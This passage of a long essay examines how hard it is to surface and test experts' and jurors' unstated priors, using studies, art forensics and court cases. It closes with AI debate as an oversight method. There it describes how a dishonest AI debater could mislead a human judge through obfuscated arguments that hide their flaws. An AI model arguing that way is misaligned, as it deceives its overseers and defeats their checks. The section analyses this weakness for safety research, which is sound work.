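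People with no experience then sorted 18 photographs, half of them of males, and got 60.5% right. One group spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and afterwards got 84% right. Another group took the test twice without instructions and fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same photographs.

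After the instructions, the novices also tended to get the same photographs wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 after. So the novices had probably learned much of what the professionals were using, rather than some other trick that happened to work.

Learning to classify the photographs did not make the novices chick sexers. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, whereas professionals working with live birds are right more than 98% of the time and can gently squeeze an ambiguous chick to watch the shape change. Biederman and Shiffrar also drew the instructed novices from one university and the uninstructed from another, rather than assigning people to the two groups at random. The sexers said that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy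 and then several years to master the rare types. A minute's reading may well replace some of those months but is less likely to replace the years, although Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would shorten them.

Chick sexing also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition almost perfectly. Sexers settled disagreements by cutting the chick open. One hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake.

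### What experts leave out

Biederman and Shiffrar got their rule by having an expert point at things. Asking experts to explain themselves works much less well. In 2014 Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck, then interviewed them in detail about the same procedure. Although the surgeons were trying to be helpful and had good reason to be complete, their teaching omitted about half of the actions and more than 70% of the decisions in the fuller account that came out of the interviews.

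People also misidentify the reasons for their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered. A cross-examiner who refuted their remarks about the knit would not have addressed the real cause of their choice.

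Better questions can help experts put more of their intuition into words. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not say how. The researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, then took them back through particular incidents and asked what they had noticed at each point. The nurses described a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and a training programme for new nurses followed.

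So these nurses had been wrong about what they could put into words, as one would expect from Collins's account of unsaid knowledge. But such studies can count an omission only if somebody later fills it in, so they would miss anything a surgeon or nurse used that no interview brought out.

### The Getty kouros

In September 1983 a marble kouros, a statue of a standing nude youth, arrived at the J. Paul Getty Museum in California. The museum bought it in 1985. If it is genuine, a Greek sculptor carved it in about 530 BC. Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, saw it in the conservation laboratory. In Artnet News' *Artful Tom, a Memoir*, he writes that he knew it was a fake "in the blink of an eye" and advised the curator not to pay.

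Documents and laboratory tests initially supported the statue's authenticity. Letters placed it in a Swiss collection from the 1930s, and geologists found a surface layer that they thought no forger could produce. Both kinds of evidence later proved unreliable. A letter dated 1952 carried a postal code that did not exist until 1972. The surface layer turned out to be mostly calcium oxalate, which can be produced by lichen but also by an acid that forgers use to clean stone.

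The J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993), which collects papers from a meeting of specialists in Athens the year before, gives reasons to doubt that this vindicates the people who had disliked the statue on sight. Forged letters discredit the statue's history, but a smuggler with a genuine statue would need an invented history too. In 1990 the museum acquired a small torso that was certainly fake and looked related, and its curator, Marion True, tried to prove that the kouros was also a forgery but could not. The torso had power-tool marks, which the kouros lacked, and the museum's staff tried more than 200 recipes for ageing marble without matching the kouros's surface under magnification.

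The laboratory evidence for authenticity was also weak. Radiocarbon dating gave the surface an age of several thousand years, but gave similar ages for crusts the scientists had made in an acid bath. A result that is about as likely for a fake as for a genuine surface has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros* reports that the nineteen experts in Athens did not reach a consensus.

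Some of the sceptics began with a feeling and could then name specific faults. Georgios Dontas reported an unfavourable impression at first glance, then listed defects such as the awkward way the beads of hair vanish where they meet the back. Evelyn Harrison thought the statue somehow looked new, and criticized its doughy curls, its narrow sloping shoulders and a plinth that looked Roman to her. Helmut Kyrieleis had "a very unpleasant feeling" about the kouros but could find nothing in its details to justify it. He declined to give an opinion, saying he had seen too few fakes to give a responsible one.

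Nobody cross-examined these scholars, but their papers contain evidence that an opponent could have used. Eleanor Guralnick had measured 25 other kouroi and found one with even narrower shoulders than this statue's. Stelios Triantis, who doubted the statue, had looked for the ridge where a sculptor working from front and back would have joined the two faces, and had not found it. Brunilde Ridgway replied that a faint ridge was visible in photographs taken before the museum reattached the arms. The plinth would have taken longer to argue over, because Ilse Kleemann considered the plinth and feet among the strongest evidence that the statue was genuine.

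Questioning would also have exposed a flaw in how critics used their reasons. Ridgway observed that when a detail of the statue matched a known kouros, critics assumed that a forger had copied it, and when it matched nothing, they assumed that the forger had not known any better. Neither finding is evidence if a critic would count either one against the statue.

John Boardman came closest to testing the intuition itself. Uneasy about the statue, he went through pictures of authentic kouroi and asked how he would react if each turned up on the market today without papers. Several would have seemed suspect to him. He gave no figures, but if, for example, 90% of fakes and 30% of genuine statues looked wrong to an expert, the expert's unease would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.

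Connoisseurs of ancient sculpture also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. They never find out about a forgery that fools everyone, and there are few complete kouroi to practise on. Scholars at first thought the kouros from Anavyssos was a fake, though it is now a standard comparison for the type.

The museum took the Getty kouros off display when it reinstalled its collection in 2018. The New York Times' *Five Must-See Artworks at the Renovated Getty Villa* (2018) quotes the museum's director, Timothy Potts, as saying, "It's fake." A *Los Angeles Times* report from a few days later, excerpted in Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018), was more guarded. In it, Potts said that the museum had not definitively established that the statue was a forgery, though scholarly opinion now leaned against its authenticity. The museum's website still described the statue as "about 530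 B.C. or modern forgery". Hoving may well have been right, but nobody has been able to confirm it.

### How much of the second premise survives

Kahneman and Klein argue that accurate intuition depends on valid cues, which must be specifiable at least in principle, even if the expert does not know what they are. If so, all reliable expertise can in principle be put into words. This follows from their theory, but they did not measure it, and Collins would presumably dispute it for the baker who knows how odd a loaf may be. Still, it fits the chick sexers and the nurses well. The premise is that *nobody* can set out the prior, but outsiders have repeatedly put into words what the experts themselves could not.

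They did so under conditions that a court or a timed debate rarely offers. Goldberg had hundreds of patients whose diagnoses were already known, and Biederman and Shiffrar had photographs of birds of known sex. A cross-examiner has only an afternoon to question a reluctant witness. Naming a cue also doesn't make it checkable. Nurses at the second hospital recognized the same signs, but learning how often the signs mislead would require comparing them with the infants' test results.

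Others can sometimes check an expert's conclusion without knowing how she reached it. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw moves that other grandmasters could not find, yet those grandmasters could see that a move was good once someone led them through it, so they didn't need access to the intuition behind it. A claim like "this kind of plan usually fails" can't be checked that way, because there is no line of play to follow. Only a record of other plans could confirm it.

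For expertise, the premise is mostly false if anyone can try to put the knowledge into words and has unlimited time, but it is often true of what the parties can put into words before the judge has to decide. It is most likely to hold where few outcomes are known, as with the kouros. Those are also the cases where experts have had the least chance to become accurate, so the priors that best resist cross-examination include many that a judge has little reason to trust.

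### Whether asking for reasons does harm

Having to explain a judgment might also make it worse. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them write a description of the robber's face. Those who did were later 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who didn't. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. A large group of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that depended on timing. Writing the description straight after the video made people 4 percentage points less likely to identify the robber, and writing it after a 20-minute delay made them 16 points less likely.

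Wilson and Schooler found something similar with preferences in 1991. Students rated five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. The ratings of students who just gave their opinion had a correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Agreement with professionals is a debatable measure, since students may reasonably prefer different jams. But analysing their reasons clearly changed the students' ratings, perhaps because they gave more weight to whatever was easiest to describe.

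The people in these experiments were not experts, and those in the robbery study had seen the stranger's face only once. Someone who has spent years naming what she sees may be much less vulnerable. Words helped the chick-sexing novices, but those words directed them to a cue that worked, whereas the jam tasters had to come up with their own.

The risk is easy to guard against, because the harm in both experiments came from putting the explanation before the judgment. An expert can record her verdict and her confidence in it before anyone asks her to justify it. If she changes her mind under questioning, the judge will have both answers, and the second is not necessarily better.

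## How courts handle what judges and jurors already believe

Parties to a trial can question an expert witness about her hunches, but they have almost no chance to question those of the judge or jurors who decide the case. In 1898 James Bradley Thayer, who taught law at Harvard, wrote that in judicial reasoning "not a step can be taken without assuming something which has not been proved". He added that the law presumes judges and juries can make such assumptions competently.

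The committee that drafted *Rule 201* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts, quoted Thayer and borrowed an example from another law professor, Kenneth Davis. When a witness to an accident mentions a car, everyone in court assumes she means a motor vehicle rather than a railway carriage, and that it probably has four wheels. Davis thought every case involves hundreds or thousands of such facts. No trial could prove them all, and nobody wants one to. But jurors also bring assumptions about who lies, who runs away and how innocent people behave, and a party might well dispute those if it knew about them.

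### The generalization behind an inference

Evidence supports a conclusion only with the help of a background generalization, an unstated belief that people or things usually behave in a certain way. Suppose a witness says that a van she saw at night was blue, and counsel replies that it was too dark to be sure. Counsel is assuming that people mistake colours more often in the dark. An opponent could ask how anyone knows this, argue that it is false, or accept it as a general rule but point out that this witness was wearing night-vision goggles.

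A generalization of this kind determines a likelihood ratio. In a hypothetical group of 100 witnesses, 20 saw a van in the dark and 80 saw one in good light. Four of the 20 got the colour wrong, but only one of the 80 did. Darkness is 4.75 times as common among the mistaken witnesses (4 out of 5) as among the accurate ones (16 out of 95). Learning that it was dark raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to 20%, or from 60% to 88% if there was already other reason to doubt the witness. Background knowledge therefore affects a verdict through the likelihood ratio as well as the prior, and an apparent disagreement between judges about the evidence may be a disagreement about how people usually behave.

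Lawyers rarely have figures like these, and a generalization can seem obvious and still be false. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman asked 261 Swedish judges whether a previous conviction for the same offence makes a defendant more likely to be guilty, and 61% accepted the generalization while 39% rejected it. Dahlman thinks it is probably false of people who reach trial, because the police look for suspects among those with criminal records and so bring more innocent people with records to court.

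Suppose that 70 out of 100 defendants are guilty, and that 40 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent have a record. Two-thirds of the defendants with a record are then guilty, compared with 70% of all defendants, so a record makes guilt slightly less likely. These numbers are invented, and a judge could not learn from experience on the bench whether the real ones are similar. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, judges get poor feedback, because they see many defendants but seldom learn, except from the verdict, which of them were guilty.

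William Twining, who wrote a textbook on analysing evidence with Terence Anderson and David Schum, calls generalizations "necessary but dangerous". Anderson (1999), in *On Generalizations I*, shows how to extract one from an inference, using a case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Gary Huddleston had sold blank videotapes in April 1985 for a supplier named Leroy Wesby. The tapes were stolen, and the only question was whether Huddleston knew. The prosecution relied partly on his offer in May to sell stolen kitchen appliances, also from Wesby. Anderson reconstructs the inference roughly as follows.

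1. The evidence is that the appliances Wesby supplied in May were stolen.
2. The conclusion is that in April Huddleston knew the tapes were stolen.
3. The generalization that seems to connect them is that someone who repeatedly sells stolen goods from one supplier probably knows that they are stolen.
4. Fitted to the facts, it becomes the claim that someone who sells stolen goods for a supplier who *later* provides other stolen goods probably knew about the earlier ones.

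The general version sounds sensible, but the defence can object to the version fitted to Huddleston's case, because nothing that happened in May could have warned him in April.

The prosecution also relied on some television sets from Wesby that Huddleston had sold in February for $28 each. The Supreme Court thought a jury could find that these were stolen, partly because the price was low and partly because Wesby's other goods were stolen. Nobody had given evidence that $28 was low for a wholesale black-and-white set in 1985. Anderson found it plausible that goods from a supplier of stolen goods are probably stolen too, but admitted that he had never dealt with such a supplier and could not choose between "most", "many" and "some". The defence could also have countered with the generalization that the government can usually trace stolen goods when it knows who supplied them. The government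 had traced the tapes and the appliances but offered no such proof about the televisions, which suggests that they may have been legitimate.

Anderson concedes that no advocate has time to do this for every step in a case. He also thinks people usually find it hard, and probably impossible, to state the exact generalization behind an inference they have made. When challenged, they offer one that would justify the inference, but it may not be what led them to it, as with the shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings.

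### Judicial notice and jury notice

Courts have a formal way to accept a fact without evidence, called judicial notice. Rule 201 lets a judge do this if nobody could reasonably dispute the fact, because it is generally known in the area or easy to look up in a source of unquestioned accuracy. A party that objects can ask for a hearing. Civil jurors must accept a judicially noticed fact, but criminal jurors may refuse. The Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Notice* describes a case in which a trial judge took judicial notice that a bank had federal deposit insurance and told the jurors that they did not have to accept this.

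The drafting committee deliberately left background generalizations out of the rule. It used two Illinois cases to show how they differ from the facts the rule covers. In 1932 the state's highest court held that the prosecution had failed to prove where a crime took place, because the court would not take notice that 7956 South Chicago Avenue was in Chicago. In 1959 it accepted testimony that a crime happened at 8900 South Anthony Avenue, reasoning that people commonly leave out the city when they give a local address. In the later case the court had used a generalization about how people talk, which the committee thought unsuitable for any formal procedure. The rule therefore lets the parties ask for a hearing about a fact that is beyond reasonable dispute, but gives them no hearing about the more debatable beliefs that jurors use to weigh the evidence.

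In 1985 the law professor John Mansfield proposed a rule of "jury notice" to fill this gap. Jurors could draw inferences from a background belief only if a substantial number of people in the community shared it. He wanted to balance the effort of proving everything formally against the unfairness to a party who cannot answer a belief she has not heard. He also wanted reliable verdicts and some recognition that different social groups are entitled to have their beliefs represented.

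Fraher (1987), in *Adjudicative Facts, Non-Evidence Facts, and Permissible Jury Background Information*, replied that a belief is not reliable just because many people hold it. Mansfield's rule would admit popular errors and exclude unpopular truths. A judge would also need to find out how many people held a belief, and Mansfield expected judges to go by what they already knew about the community, so the rule would have replaced the jurors' untested beliefs with the judge's.

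Mansfield meant to regulate only beliefs about facts and to leave jurors' values alone. Fraher doubted that anyone could separate the two. In one mock-jury experiment, white jurors were more likely to find Hispanic defendants guilty, and rated them less likeable, less intelligent and more dishonest. In several such experiments, jurors' beliefs about race and sex made the most difference when the evidence was neither very weak nor very strong. The example of the two judges gives a reason to expect this, since the verdict depends on the priors when the likelihood ratio is middling.

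Fraher would instead set the limit according to what the parties are disputing. He would let a member of the Flat Earth Society serve on a murder jury as long as the curvature of the earth played no part in the case. But he thinks a former Marine should not use his training in strangulation to persuade the other jurors how the victim died. This rule would keep untested knowledge away from the issues the parties have identified, but jurors could still use any generalization that neither party has noticed.

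### Jurors with special knowledge

Medieval English courts wanted jurors who knew about the case. They chose neighbours of the parties, and in fourteenth-century London members of the relevant guild often decided trade disputes. Lawyers on the Continent, by contrast, thought judges should not rely on their private knowledge of a case. Gratian, who compiled a collection of church law in about 1140, taught that a judge who had seen a murder could not convict the killer unless other eyewitnesses proved it at a formal trial. Modern courts also bar judges and jurors from relying on private knowledge of the facts, but they still expect jurors to use their general experience. A juror's professional knowledge does not fit neatly under either rule.

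In *People v. Maragh* (2000), the New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial after two nurses on the jury had shared their own medical opinions during deliberations. The prosecution argued that Michael Maragh had punched his girlfriend in the abdomen and that she died of internal bleeding. The defence attributed her death to an air bubble in her bloodstream, and one of its experts testified that she had not lost enough blood to die of it. One nurse told the other jurors that such a loss could cause fatal heart fibrillation and that she had seen this happen to patients. The other gave them her own estimate of the blood loss. The jury convicted Maragh of criminally negligent homicide.

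The lower appeal court noted in Cetient's *People v. Maragh* that the first nurse was asked during jury selection whether she could consider medical evidence without using her expertise. She replied, "I won't say that my experience won't affect what I believe".

The Court of Appeals objected to jurors who share a specialized assessment of an important issue with the others as if it were evidence. In a later case (FindLaw), a New York court refused a new trial although a juror had relied on his nursing training. His knowledge agreed with the medical evidence, and he had not told the other jurors about it. New York therefore restricts what an expert juror may say more than what he may believe. This keeps the other jurors from deferring to his expertise, but also from questioning it. Post reported in *Experts on Juries* (2006) that New York was then the only American court system that instructed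 professionals to keep their expertise out of the jury room.

The line between expertise and experience is also hard to draw. In *People v Davis*, Justice Hall (2011) pointed out that a former drug addict on a jury may know how much of a drug one person would use, although courts hear expert evidence on that question. The juror at issue in that case was a property lawyer who had allegedly told the other jurors that they must convict on all the charges or none, and the court let the verdict stand.

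### Jury selection and the closed jury room

Before an American trial, lawyers and the judge question possible jurors during *voir dire*. This is the parties' best chance to learn about a juror's priors, and they can ask the court to remove someone who has already made up her mind. Cox (2026), in *Judging What Jurors Know*, argues that courts use voir dire badly. At Harvey Weinstein's trial in New York, the court screened possible jurors for experience of sexual assault, then let a psychiatrist explain to the remaining jurors how victims behave.

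Under the law of expert evidence, judges also have to guess what jurors know when deciding whether an expert would help the jury. Some judges have held that ordinary people already understand why a suspect might confess falsely, while others, with the same research before them, have let experts explain it. In one comparison, lay people rated interrogation tactics as less coercive than specialists did, so the judges who relied on common knowledge may have overestimated it. Cox suggests that a court should find out what the chosen jurors know before it decides whether to allow the expert. This would reveal only the priors that a lawyer thinks to ask about and that a juror is able and willing to describe.

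Courts will not normally hear evidence about how a jury reached its verdict. The New York Courts' *Competency of juror* lists exceptions, such as outside influence, experiments by jurors, and professional expertise that a juror shared on an important issue. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the US Supreme Court added an exception for clear statements of racial bias. A former police officer on the jury had told the others that the defendant was guilty because Mexican men take whatever they want. Others could complain about this generalization because he had said it aloud.

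Observing jury deliberations might not reveal much about what jurors already believe. Fraher cites a 1983 study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington in which mock jurors hardly ever mentioned their background beliefs or values. They discussed degrees of murder and manslaughter in formal legal terms, and their beliefs about people stayed mostly implicit.

### R v Adams

At Denis Adams's 1995 rape trial in England, the defence tried to have jurors put numbers on their beliefs. According to the Open University, the victim described her attacker as 20 to 25 years old. Adams was 37, she thought he looked 40 to 42, and she did not pick him out of a line-up. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi. The only evidence against him was a DNA match, which a prosecution expert estimated 1 in 200 million unrelated people would share.

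His lawyers feared that this enormous figure would swamp everything in his favour. They called the statistician Peter Donnelly, as Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* explains, to show the jury how Bayes' rule combines different kinds of evidence. The prosecution accepted the method. The defence also disputed the DNA figure and put it at 1 in 20 million. With that figure, and with illustrative numbers for the rest, the calculation ran like this:

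| | Likelihood ratio for guilt | Odds of guilt so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | 1 to 200,000 |
| Victim did not identify Adams | 1/9 | 1 to 1.8 million |
| Alibi from former girlfriend | 1/2 | 1 to 3.6 million |
| DNA match | 20 million | 5.6 to 1 |

Odds of 5.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 85%. The DNA match alone would have given 99%, so the other evidence lowered the probability considerably. With the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million, the same calculation gives 98%.

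Some of these numbers are much easier to argue about than others. The defence based the starting odds on the number of men of a suitable age living nearby and the chance that the attacker was local. An opponent could check the population figure and propose a wider area. A juror who started with odds of 1 to 2 million instead would end with a 36% probability of guilt. For the alibi ratio, the defence assumed a probability of 0.5 that the girlfriend would give such evidence if Adams was innocent and 0.25 if he was guilty. No record exists that could show whether those figures are right.

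The jury convicted Adams, and he appealed. In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the trial judge had not told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they did not want to use the formula. The court also strongly criticized the formula, saying it would plunge the jury into needless complexity and distract them from "their proper task". The judges thought jurors should jointly apply their common sense and knowledge of the world, and worried that jurors who broadly agreed about the strength of some evidence might choose different numbers for it.

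At the retrial, experts from both sides helped prepare a questionnaire that took jurors through the calculation. The second jury also convicted, and in 1997 the Court of Appeal dismissed another appeal and repeated its criticism.

The court's concern about complexity was reasonable. A juror who has to invent a dozen probabilities may produce a precise answer from guesses that she would never defend individually. But writing numbers down does not create the differences between jurors. Two jurors who would write odds of 1 to 2,000 and 1 to 2 million disagree just as much if they write nothing, and they may not notice that they disagree.

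Courts still use a simpler version of the same reasoning. The Open University gives an example of a direction in which the judge tells jurors that a few other people would also match the DNA, and asks them to decide from the other evidence whether the defendant or one of those people is guilty. Jurors who follow this direction apply a prior, possibly without knowing it, because they treat everyone who matches as equally likely to be the culprit before considering the other evidence.

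### Sally Clark

The trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor, shows what can happen when nobody compares the priors. Her two baby sons had died suddenly, in December 1996 and January 1998, and in November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering them. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared a figure of about 1 in 8,500 for one such death.

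Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one child to cot death may be at greater risk of losing another. Worse, a juror could easily mistake the figure, an estimate of how often two cot deaths happen in a family, for the chance that Clark was innocent.

Mothers who murder two babies are also extremely rare. Since both boys had died, the jury needed to know which of two unlikely explanations was less unlikely. If double murders had also happened in 1 family in 73 million, the odds would have been even. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about 9 to 1. On that estimate, and if these were the only possible explanations, a juror should have started with a probability of murder of about 10%. The medical evidence would then have needed a likelihood ratio of 171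 to raise it to 95%.

Statisticians submitted reports for Clark's first appeal in 2000, but the court upheld the convictions. Her lawyers later learned that a prosecution pathologist had not disclosed test results pointing to a bacterial infection in the younger boy, and a second appeal succeeded in 2003, after she had spent more than three years in prison.

This prior was open to argument. Hill worked from published statistics, so either side could have put such a comparison to the jury, and the other could have challenged it, perhaps by asking how many murders the authorities had recorded as cot deaths. The trial went wrong because the people in it didn't see that they needed to ask about the prior, and neither side can expose a mistake that it doesn't recognize or know how to explain.

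### Scott v. Harris

Better statistics would have helped in Clark's case, but sometimes people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and more data would not settle the disagreement. In 2001 a sheriff's deputy in Georgia, Timothy Scott, ended a car chase by ramming the car of 19-year-old Victor Harris. The crash left Harris paralysed, and he sued. A camera in a police car had recorded the chase. In 2007, after watching the video, eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices decided that no reasonable juror could deny that Harris had put the public in serious danger, so the case never went to a jury.

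Justice John Paul Stevens saw less danger in the same video. He suggested that his colleagues might have reacted more calmly if they had learned to drive when people routinely overtook slower cars on two-lane roads. This was a claim about the other eight justices' background knowledge, and counsel probably could not have cross-examined them about it.

In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested the Court's confidence by showing the video to a diverse sample of 1,350 Americans. About three-quarters agreed that the police were justified in using deadly force. But Black Americans, people on low incomes, residents of the Northeast, self-described liberals and Democrats, and people who valued equality and social solidarity tended to see the facts more favourably to Harris.

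The participants heard no arguments from lawyers and did not talk to one another, so the study cannot show whether a trial would have brought their views closer together. Whether a chase is worth its risks is partly a question of values, but participants also disagreed about a question of fact, which was how dangerous Harris's driving was. They could not judge that from the video without some prior view of how such chases usually end. Without claiming that the dissenters were right, Kahan and colleagues recommend that before declaring that no reasonable person could see the evidence differently, a judge should consider who might, and whether those people form a recognizable part of the community.

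### The case for leaving priors alone

Courts have reasons for examining jurors' beliefs so little. Hall quotes New York's highest court praising a lay jury's "collective intelligence and experience". Twelve jurors have together known many more mothers, drivers and business partners than a single judge has, and the other eleven may talk one juror out of an odd belief.

The *Scott v. Harris* study helps to show when pooling jurors' views works. If a quarter of the population would see a video differently from the majority, a jury of twelve drawn at random has about a 97% chance of including at least one such person. For a view that only a tenth of the population holds, the chance falls to 72%. The dissenting juror must then speak up, and the others have to listen. If they change their minds, they may not do so for a good reason, since the minority may be wrong. Pooling also cannot correct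 an error that all twelve share, and jurors may share many because they read the same newspapers and watch the same crime dramas. The *Maragh* rule weakens this safeguard further by keeping an expert juror from contributing the experience that the others most lack.

The law also has rules that limit priors without measuring them. Under the presumption of innocence, jurors may not treat the arrest or the charge as a sign of guilt. If they also regard the defendant as no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who could have committed the crime, they start with a prior much like the 1 to 200,000 in *Adams*. The presumption cannot mean a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could justify a conviction.

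The burden of proof then determines how far the evidence must move the jury. Courts avoid giving a number for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose it is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A juror who starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 200,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 million, while one who starts at 1 to 100 needs a ratio of only 1,900. A high standard of proof therefore gives much less protection if jurors start with a high prior, and nobody checks their priors. Even so, the two rules serve their purpose, which is to make wrongful convictions less likely while accepting more wrongful acquittals. Jurors don't need to agree on any numbers for this to work.

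Neither rule covers the generalizations that jurors use to weigh evidence. A juror can presume a man innocent and still dismiss his alibi because it comes from his mother. Protection is even weaker in civil cases, because the lower standard of proof lets moderate differences between priors change the verdict, as they did for the two judges.

Fraher defends the jury as a "black box" partly because a single verdict from a cross-section of the community, given without reasons, lets people accept an outcome about which they may be deeply divided. He agrees with the limit argument that no amount of debate can resolve some matters of perception and belief, and he would leave those matters to a representative group. This may be a good way to share power, but it does not test what the group believes. When relevant records exist, as they did for cot deaths, the case for leaving priors unexamined is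 much weaker.

It is hard to say how often the unexamined priors are wrong, because courts rarely learn the truth from any source other than the trial. The best-known comparison of judges with juries, by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel in 1966, covered 3,576 American criminal trials. Fraher reports that judge and jury disagreed about the outcome in 33.8% of them, despite having sat through the same trial. Some of those disagreements arose because the jury had more sympathy for the defendant or a different idea of reasonable doubt, and the study had no independent way to tell whether judge or jury was right.

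## What debate between AI systems can and cannot verify

Jurors have to weigh a whole case at once, and nobody can tell afterwards how much their verdict depended on the evidence and how much on their priors. AI debate is meant to give the judge a much smaller task. The two debaters look for the point that would settle their dispute, and the judge rules only on that point.

### How a dispute narrows to one question

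In the recursive form of debate, one AI system defends an answer by breaking it into subclaims. Its opponent picks a subclaim to attack, the first system breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the two continue until they reach a claim a human can judge directly. The tree of possible arguments may be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues add that a debater who drops one line of argument for another should lose.

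Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are really 6. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 7, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
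| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 only | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add up Alice's numbers and, at the end, notice that 15 is 3 times 5. About thirty splits would be enough for a count of the primes up to a billion.

Irving and colleagues generalize this into a theorem. Through debate, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can get the right answer to any question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. Computer scientists call this class of questions PSPACE, and "modest" means growing polynomially with the length of the question. The theorem assumes that the judge decides the last question correctly and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Bob could expose Alice because he knew the true count in every range. Irving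 and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach this limit.

They also point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The colleague's memories of past conferences present much the same problem, since the organizer cannot look at them.

Critics of debate have asked how it could work when the judge lacks most of the relevant knowledge. For example, a person from 1800 might have to judge whether a time traveller had played the video game *Fortnite* before setting out. The traveller would seem to have to explain electricity, computers and the internet first. Defenders reply that the judge never needs to understand the whole explanation. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the dispute might narrow to whether two balloons rubbed on hair push each other apart, which the judge can see. The opponent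 gets only one such challenge, so the judge also has some reason to trust the claims a capable opponent chose not to attack.

This answer works well for electricity but less well for the rest of the traveller's claim. Once the judge accepts that the game is possible, he must still decide whether this traveller played it that day. That depends on how many people in the traveller's time play such games and how often they lie about it, neither of which the judge can learn from balloons.

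### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they had learned by having people play the debaters, mostly on physics problems. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason in steps, as in logic or computation, and the other is to learn from data and generalize, as in pattern matching or Bayesian updating. They wrote that debate focuses on verifying things through step-by-step reasoning.

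People working on debate had themselves identified something close to the limit argument. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes called debate "extremely inefficient" at extracting knowledge of the second kind. Her example was a heuristic that has worked on all the training data a model has seen. If a debater cited it, the judge could check it only by going through the training data, and could not do that every time such a question came up.

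Her complaint is about the effort required, so it is milder than the second premise of the limit argument. Unlike the conference colleague, a model has a record of what it learned from, its training data, and someone could test the heuristic against that record outside the debate. Within a debate, though, the judge cannot check either "this worked on everything I have seen" or "this kind of plan usually fails".

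Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could at least verify any claim with an argument that people could follow step by step, however long. Their experiments made them doubt this too.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In one example, debaters are asked whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any factors besides 1 and itself. It is the product of two large primes, and a quick test proves that it has such factors, but no known method could find them in a practical time.

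The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has a prime factor smaller than itself, cites the result of a primality test, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factor. It picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. It therefore has to guess, and after twenty rounds of halving the range, there is about a one in a million chance that the remaining range still contains the smaller factor.

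Each debater can claim that the other's proof contains a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that mistakes in a proof about primality tests are fairly easy to find, whereas factors are hard to find. Failing to find a mistake is therefore evidence that the proof is correct, but failing to find factors is much weaker evidence that none exist. As far as they could tell, though, debaters could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions in their study. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim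 supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false premises to support almost anything.

The judge must then decide how likely an argument of this length and kind is to contain a fatal flaw, and the debaters disagree about this prior. The honest debater may know that its opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one, but Barnes and Christiano note that it may know this only through "an intuition based on seeing many examples", which it cannot convey to the judge. An unarguable prior can therefore decide even a debate about physics or arithmetic, where a human could check each step.

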